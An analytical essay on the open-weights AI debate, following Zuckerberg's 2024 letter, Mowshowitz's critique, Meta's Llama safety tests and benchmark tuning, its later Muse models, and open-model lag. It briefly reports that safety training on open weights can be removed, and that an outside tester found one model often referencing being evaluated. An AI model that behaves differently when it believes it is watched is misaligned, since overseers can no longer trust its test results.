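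Programmers can read Linux's source code, but researchers studying Llama get its weights without the data used to train it. Kapoor and colleagues consider weights essential for several kinds of research on safety and on how models work. But they point out that researchers also need the training data to find out, for example, how a model acquired a bias. Llama therefore allows some of the scrutiny that Zuckerberg's argument depends on, but less than Linux does.

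Zuckerberg divided the possible harms into intentional and unintentional ones. Mowshowitz objected that he then treated every unintentional harm as somebody's mistake. Companies might each hand more decisions to AI agents because their competitors were doing so, until people lost control of something important, even though nobody wanted that or made an error. Closed models could produce the same race, but Mowshowitz argued that with open models nobody could slow it down without monitoring computers everywhere.

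Mowshowitz had two objections to the idea that defenders would win with more computing power. He argued that Meta can protect its networks because its tools are better than its attackers', and that giving everyone the same model removes this advantage. He saw no reason to assume that extra computing power would make up for the loss. He also pointed out that some threats have no obvious defender. Zuckerberg himself had been less certain in April. When podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether stronger AI would also protect people from biological weapons, Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that."

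#### Theft and national security

Mowshowitz agreed with Zuckerberg that security at American AI companies was woefully inadequate, but concluded instead that they should lock down their labs. He quoted Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, who approved of releasing this model but rejected the argument from theft. Heim argued that a government that steals a model has reason to keep it secret and exploit it, whereas publication gives it to everyone, including criminals and terrorists. He added that weights are easier to protect than ideas or code, because a thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes without being noticed.

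Mowshowitz then used the same premise to argue against Zuckerberg. If nobody can keep a model secret, hostile actors will get every dangerous model, and the time to prevent that is before anyone builds one. Someone who really believes theft is inevitable should therefore want more control over development.

National security was also his main reservation about Llama 3.1 itself. He worried that the release would help America's rivals build their own models, and expected this to be its largest effect, though not yet very large. In April he had named China as an obvious winner from such a release. He had also warned that the licence would bind American companies while foreign ones ignored it. One clause he had in mind barred companies from using Llama to train other models, and Meta relaxed it for Llama 3.1.

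Zuckerberg claimed that openness would help America keep its lead, which Mowshowitz found baffling, since nobody maintains Linux to give America an advantage in operating systems. Zuckerberg made a better argument on the podcast, where he said that the best protection against an adversary with stronger AI was a good open model that became the standard. That might help if the adversary were ahead, but a free model would also help an adversary that was behind to catch up.

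#### A world without open models

Zuckerberg contrasted a world of open models with a world that had none. Mowshowitz called the second a "fever dream" that hardly anyone was proposing. He had no objection to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. He wanted some upper limit on how capable open models could be, which could rise as the world adapted, or at least a requirement that they follow ordinary safety rules. He did not say how high the limit should be, and wrote in April that "we could talk price".

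Others held similar views. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that open models should trail the most capable ones by a year or two, so that the world could prepare. It also proposed a mandatory waiting period before release if open models caught up, so that people could first use the new model to strengthen their defences. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports Mowshowitz on the politics. According to the post, a few people had proposed policies that open models could not survive, but regarded this as collateral damage.

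Still, the threat Zuckerberg described had some basis. The policy analyst Dean Ball gave two examples in *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"* (2024). The Center for AI Safety had proposed what he called a de facto ban on open models much weaker than Llama 3.1, and a report by the company Gladstone AI for the US State Department had proposed making the release of such a model a felony. A limit that low would allow some open models, but none that could compete. A moving limit is moderate only if it moves, and Mowshowitz did not explain who would move it or on what evidence.

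#### Catastrophic risk and the change of tone

Mowshowitz's most serious charge was that the letter did not mention catastrophic or existential risk, "even to deny" that it was a concern. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Zuckerberg briefly mentioned fears that models might copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. He classed these as unintentional harms, which he expected openness to reduce. But the charge is fair on the questions that follow from Mowshowitz's argument, because Zuckerberg did not explain how scrutiny would stop a dangerous model already in circulation, or what Meta would do if it trained one.

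Zuckerberg had been more careful on the podcast. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he told Patel, and he promised to hold a model back if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible. He declined to name such a change in advance, and said the test was whether Meta could mitigate the bad behaviour. But as Patel pointed out, safeguards can be removed from an open model.

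In July Mowshowitz saw Zuckerberg as a "True Believer on a mission" who was pledging to release models openly whatever the circumstances. This goes further than the evidence, because Zuckerberg could be enthusiastic about open models without dropping the earlier condition. Mowshowitz himself allowed for a more innocent reading, that once Zuckerberg had decided to release the 405B model, he had little reason to voice doubts until he wanted to withhold a model.

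### Did Meta test the right model?

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research warned that people could cheaply remove Llama's safety training and that Meta could never undo the release. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher at Meta, replied politely and pointed to the security tests that Meta had published with the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which Saxe co-wrote, describes these tests.

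His reply partly answers the third step of Mowshowitz's argument. Mowshowitz wrote that he would count Meta's results only if the testers had used a deliberately unsafe version of the model. For the phishing test, they used a "helpful-only" Llama, without safety tuning, and had it try to talk simulated victims into compromising their security. Human graders gave it an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. But the victims were language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. Mowshowitz noticed that in Meta's paper the 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the larger 405B model in only 14%, and wondered whether this was because the 70B model had been the judge. The 70B model had also played the victim, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model would be better at deceiving a person.

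A second test involved 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge without Llama and then an hour on a similar one with it. Novices completed 22% more stages with Llama and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, with such varied results, the study could detect only large effects. Because everyone used Llama second, practice could also have inflated the novices' gain. The study is good evidence that Llama doesn't help attackers dramatically, but a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

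To test whether Llama would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack, Meta gave pairs of people six hours to plan a fictitious one, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. Experts scored the plans and found no significant benefit from the model. Mowshowitz had wanted testers to add tools and software around the model, as a real attacker might, and Meta did so, giving Llama web search, hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. But his main condition was that testers use a version without safety training, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not specify whether these pairs had one.

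None of the tests covered what a determined attacker might achieve by training the model further. Wan and colleagues list this among the limits of their test of autonomous hacking, in which Llama did not break into any machines. So Mowshowitz was too dismissive of the tests, but his central criticism of them still holds. Even perfect results for Llama 3.1 would not affect the rest of his argument, since he already believed this model was safe enough.

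### How much does an open model add?

Ball argued that people worried about AI safety had predicted serious danger from models at this level, and that policymakers should give less weight to their next predictions because these now looked "a bit silly". He also praised Meta for describing its tests for catastrophic risk in more detail than other leading developers, but advised readers to treat any company's tests of itself with some skepticism.

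It is reasonable to judge forecasters by their records, but Mowshowitz had not made the failed prediction. He wrote in April that since Llama 2 he had been concerned about an open release of Llama 4, and that even Llama 4 would probably be fine. Ball conceded that the next generation might prove the worriers right. The two disagreed more deeply about what AI will become. Ball expected it to spread through the economy as one more layer of computing, with open and closed models competing. Mowshowitz expected AI systems to become more than mere tools, and thought that advocates of open weights generally assumed this could not happen. Someone who shares Ball's view has little reason to expect a catastrophic model.

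Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds beyond what attackers can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They call this marginal risk, and the question does not depend on either picture. To assess it, an analyst describes the threat and the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce.

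This method corrects the common error of showing that a model can give dangerous information without checking whether the same information is already on Wikipedia. Mowshowitz had reasoned similarly in April, when he gave the largest Llama 3 model, then unreleased, a higher safety figure because he assumed others would release similar models. But the method does not refute his argument about the future. Kapoor and colleagues leave out AI takeover scenarios and unforeseen risks, and they do not offer their framework as a complete guide to release decisions. Their low risk estimate for software flaws also assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, which Mowshowitz doubted.

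If a developer compares each new model only with the open models already available, every release may pass because it adds only a little risk. The total risk would still grow, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. Comparing an open release with a closed release of the same model avoids this problem, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for that comparison.

A week after Llama 3.1 came out, the US government adopted the idea of marginal risk in the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It admitted that evidence of danger might emerge only after someone had developed or released a model with dangerous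 abilities.

Evidence that an open model is dangerous comes too late if it arrives after release. Monitoring can still work if the danger appears first in a closed model, because the lag before open models catch up gives everyone else time to react. The agency therefore wanted the government to measure that lag. In his letter, Zuckerberg promised to close it with Llama models that he expected to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year.

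## Llama 4, Meta's change of course and open-weight models since

Zuckerberg repeated his promise in January 2025. He told investors that the goal of Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that the goal of Llama 4 was to lead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the statement on his blog.

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for each token, or word fragment. Each uses 17 billion parameters at a time. That makes them fast on data-centre chips, but the computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory, and Mowshowitz pointed out that neither model would run on a consumer graphics card. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a far larger model it was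 still training.

Mowshowitz had been uneasy about an open release of Llama 4 ever since Llama 2, but when he reviewed it a few days after the launch, he complained that it wasn't any good. He presumed that, at least until Behemoth arrived, the main protection against catastrophic misuse was the models' lack of ability.

### The test results

Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. Mowshowitz thought Meta had picked the benchmarks and the rivals to make Maverick look good. The testing firm Artificial Analysis confirmed the scores, but only on the benchmarks Meta had chosen. So he gathered every independent result he could find.

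On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, Maverick scored 4.38% and Scout 0.5%. Both scored zero on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens of text and Maverick 1 million, but on a test of reading long stories Llama 4 did worse than any model the testers had seen, even at 60,000 tokens. Mowshowitz remarked that it is easy to offer a long context but much harder to make it useful. Maverick also did badly at creative writing, and on two other tests it scored below Meta's own older and smaller Llama 3.3 70B.

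Maverick had some better results. It did reasonably well on LiveBench, a general benchmark, finishing just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, and placed in the middle of the field on an unusual machine-learning test. A user called xjdr, comparing only open models, found it particularly good at calling software tools and working as an agent. Mowshowitz conceded that it might have a niche there once people learned how to use it, but noted that Meta was not marketing it as a specialist model.

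A commenter on LessWrong thought nobody should have been surprised. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For Maverick that gives 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The commenter reckoned this was half of what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for V3, and a hundredth of what the latest frontier models had needed. It was also about a seventeenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Maverick also did not write out its reasoning before answering. The commenter thought a strong model would have been a remarkable feat with so little compute, so a mediocre one did not change their view of Meta's competence.

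This explains the scores well, although the figures for rival models are estimates. It doesn't excuse the advertising, because Meta knew how little compute it had used when it presented Maverick as the best multimodal model in its class.

### The Arena score

Llama 4's best result was its Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta's launch announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download.

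Three days after the launch, the leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests. In a statement that Willison reproduces, they wrote that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They changed their rules to prevent a repeat and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

The version of a model that people prefer on Arena may not be the most useful one to release. Training a model to win Arena's votes probably improves it at first, because people often prefer the more helpful answer. But voters also reward length, enthusiasm and flattery, so a model trained to win votes will learn these too, and will keep adding them after they stop being useful to the person asking. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people make it their target. Mowshowitz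 read some of Maverick's winning answers and found them "absurdly obnoxious and bad". He suspected the same effect explained why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 ranked so low.

Zuckerberg more or less agreed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast a few weeks later, he called Sonnet 3.7 a great model that was nowhere near the top of Arena, and said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top. He said the released model ranked lower because it lacked that tuning. His criticism of Arena is fair, but it is a poor defence of Meta, which had put the tuned model's score in its launch announcement.

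### What Mowshowitz accused Meta of

Mowshowitz firmly concluded that Meta now belonged among the labs "whose pronouncements about model capabilities are not to be trusted" and which do not follow the industry's norms. Until Meta showed otherwise, he would no longer group it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. He was much more hesitant about whether Meta had cheated.

The more serious accusation, which was circulating unverified, was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to the tests. Mowshowitz assumed this was probably false. Other results did look to him like cheating, but he said that anyone who trains on more than 22 trillion tokens, much of it from the internet, will pick up test questions by accident unless they work hard to keep them out. Meta might just not have cared enough to do so. He opened a prediction market on whether Meta had cheated to get its Arena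 rank, and thought the truth would probably never come out.

Meta denied training on test sets. An executive who has since left wrote in April 2025 that "we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, explains that Meta had tuned particular versions for prominent benchmarks, reported their scores and released different models. LeCun's admission supports the charge Mowshowitz made with confidence, that Meta gamed the benchmarks, but does not establish that Meta trained on test sets, which he doubted.

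### The licence

Mowshowitz also disliked Llama 4's licence, writing, "Be open, or be closed." The licence restricted use by large companies and required anyone who built on the model to display the Llama name and obey Meta's usage policy. He said European companies got no licence at all. He repeated his 2024 objection that such terms bind only those who respect them, and again had China in mind.

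Mowshowitz's complaint can be reconciled with his support for limits on open models if the limits he cared about were ones a developer could enforce. Meta had no practical way to hold a foreign government to its usage policy, so the licence burdened law-abiding users and added little safety. That burden may have been small. Mowshowitz said the issue would be a big deal only if the models were good, and Willison observed that users could by then choose Google's Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen instead. Willison thought the licence had become a liability for Meta.

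### Meta closes its models, then opens some

Meta never released Behemoth. The LessWrong commenter estimated that training it would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations, only 35% more than Llama 3.1 405B and perhaps a sixth of what the leading closed models had used. The commenter thought this small increase mattered far more than Maverick's scores, because it suggested that Meta had dropped plans for a much bigger training run.

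Instead Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI division. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data firm Scale AI to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered some engineers tens of millions of dollars in pay. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a memo on superintelligence in which he cited safety concerns and promised to be "rigorous" about what Meta opened. When an analyst asked about this, he replied that his thinking had not particularly changed and that Meta had never opened everything it built, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

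Meta released the new group's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Zuckerberg was still promising open models later in the Muse family.

Mowshowitz was pleased with Meta's change in safety policy, though not with the model. In *AI #164* (2026) he reported that Meta seemed to have completely rewritten the policy and now took the risk of losing control of an AI seriously, a change that "goes hand in hand with finally moving to closed source". Meta had also published a 158-page safety report, which he said he would not have time to read. He also cited a finding by Apollo Research, an outside tester, that Spark's outputs more often referred to being under evaluation than those of any other model it had examined. That makes good behaviour in such tests harder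 to interpret, as with Gemini 3 Pro.

Mowshowitz did not consider Spark a frontier model. Because of what Meta had done with Llama 4, he presumed Spark would be less useful than its benchmarks implied. Almost nobody had reacted to it, even when he asked. He quoted François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, who called it "overoptimized for public benchmark numbers". The head of Vals AI, which had tested Spark before its release, called it a step change from Llama 4 and said Meta was competitive again. Williams described the first reviews as mostly positive but shared the suspicion about the scores.

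When Spark 1.1 followed in July, Mowshowitz again called it progress but not frontier, and he found some details of the announcement suspicious. He seemed surprised that it had ranked first in a test of political even-handedness from the Center for AI Safety. The test rewards models for treating paired requests alike, which he had caught Gemini failing to do in 2024.

#### The return to open weights

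In August 2026 Meta changed direction again. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the terms Mowshowitz had objected to. It also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day. In it he asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have it. He drew much the same contrast in his 2024 letter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg also attacked American "restrictions" for helping "foreign labs".

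Meta released the weights of Spark 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, as it had promised (PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they are the same model). The model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, and runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it released the weights because people should be free to run advanced models at home and because open weights help safety research. The model's licence was less generous than Glimmer's, with some commercial restrictions.

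Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and reported strong safeguards in every category it measured. Mowshowitz rejected this kind of assurance in 2024, since anyone who downloads a model can train the safeguards away. Meta also said the model had met its framework's thresholds for release, but it had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights.

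Meta was once more publishing large models but holding back its strongest, although it wrote in the same announcement, "We want everyone to have access to the best models." Three days earlier it had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, which customers could use through Meta's paid interface for developers and its coding tool, as The Rundown's *Muse Wonder* (2026) explains.

### Open-weight models without Meta

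Other companies had meanwhile taken over the role Zuckerberg wanted for Llama. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of the key open-weight models. Meta's last entry is Llama 3.1. Of the eleven models after it, ten come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The other is OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025.

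Mowshowitz had anticipated some of this in his Llama 4 review. He wrote that Meta, despite having vastly greater resources, seemed to be trying to copy DeepSeek and falling short. He called Google's Gemma 3 the best American open model and expected OpenAI to compete for that position soon.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the date each open model's weights became public with the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of general ability.

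| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

A model's lag grows after its release. By 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. These comparisons leave out models that closed labs have built but not released, so the lag behind the best existing models is greater.

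The lag in hacking ability is longer and matters more to Mowshowitz's argument. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch's index of such skills. In April 2026 Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos model only to selected security firms, so that they could repair important software first. If the same lag applied to Mythos, the firms had until October or November before anyone could download a comparable model, though it may not apply, because Mythos was an unusually large jump. A lag of six to seven months is far shorter than the year or two that one Effective Altruism Forum proposal had wanted between the best closed models and open ones.

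On the day Raschka made his comparison, American security agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged everyone to move quickly to new forms of encryption. Writing about the appeal that same day, Mowshowitz warned that AI would keep acquiring abilities nobody had planned for. Some of these could have "rather terrifying consequences", he wrote, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. A lead gives those companies time to find a weakness and warn people before everyone has a tool that can exploit it. He did not say how large the lead had to be, but three months is not long to replace the world's encryption.

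### His predictions about Llama

Mowshowitz's most confident prediction in 2024 was that releasing Llama 3.1 would do no serious direct harm. More than two years later, nobody has traced a catastrophe to it. That is what he expected, though one good outcome isn't enough to tell whether the chance of safety was 99% or 90%. He was also right that Llama 4 would probably be fine, though partly because it was weak.

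Mowshowitz doubted that Llama would become the industry's standard, and Lambert's timeline supports his view. Still, the older models have lasted better than that suggests. Williams found that researchers still like the Llama 3 series, and in February 2026 a Canadian start-up announced a chip that runs only the smallest Llama 3.1 model. But developers who wanted the best open model had long since switched from Llama to other models.

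Mowshowitz expected Meta to keep releasing its best models until somebody stopped it, and he was wrong. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. By then Meta had already chosen to withhold Behemoth and Muse Spark, and when it returned to open weights it kept Wonder for itself. Zuckerberg's remark on the podcast in 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything was a better guide to what Meta would do than the letter that had so alarmed Mowshowitz.
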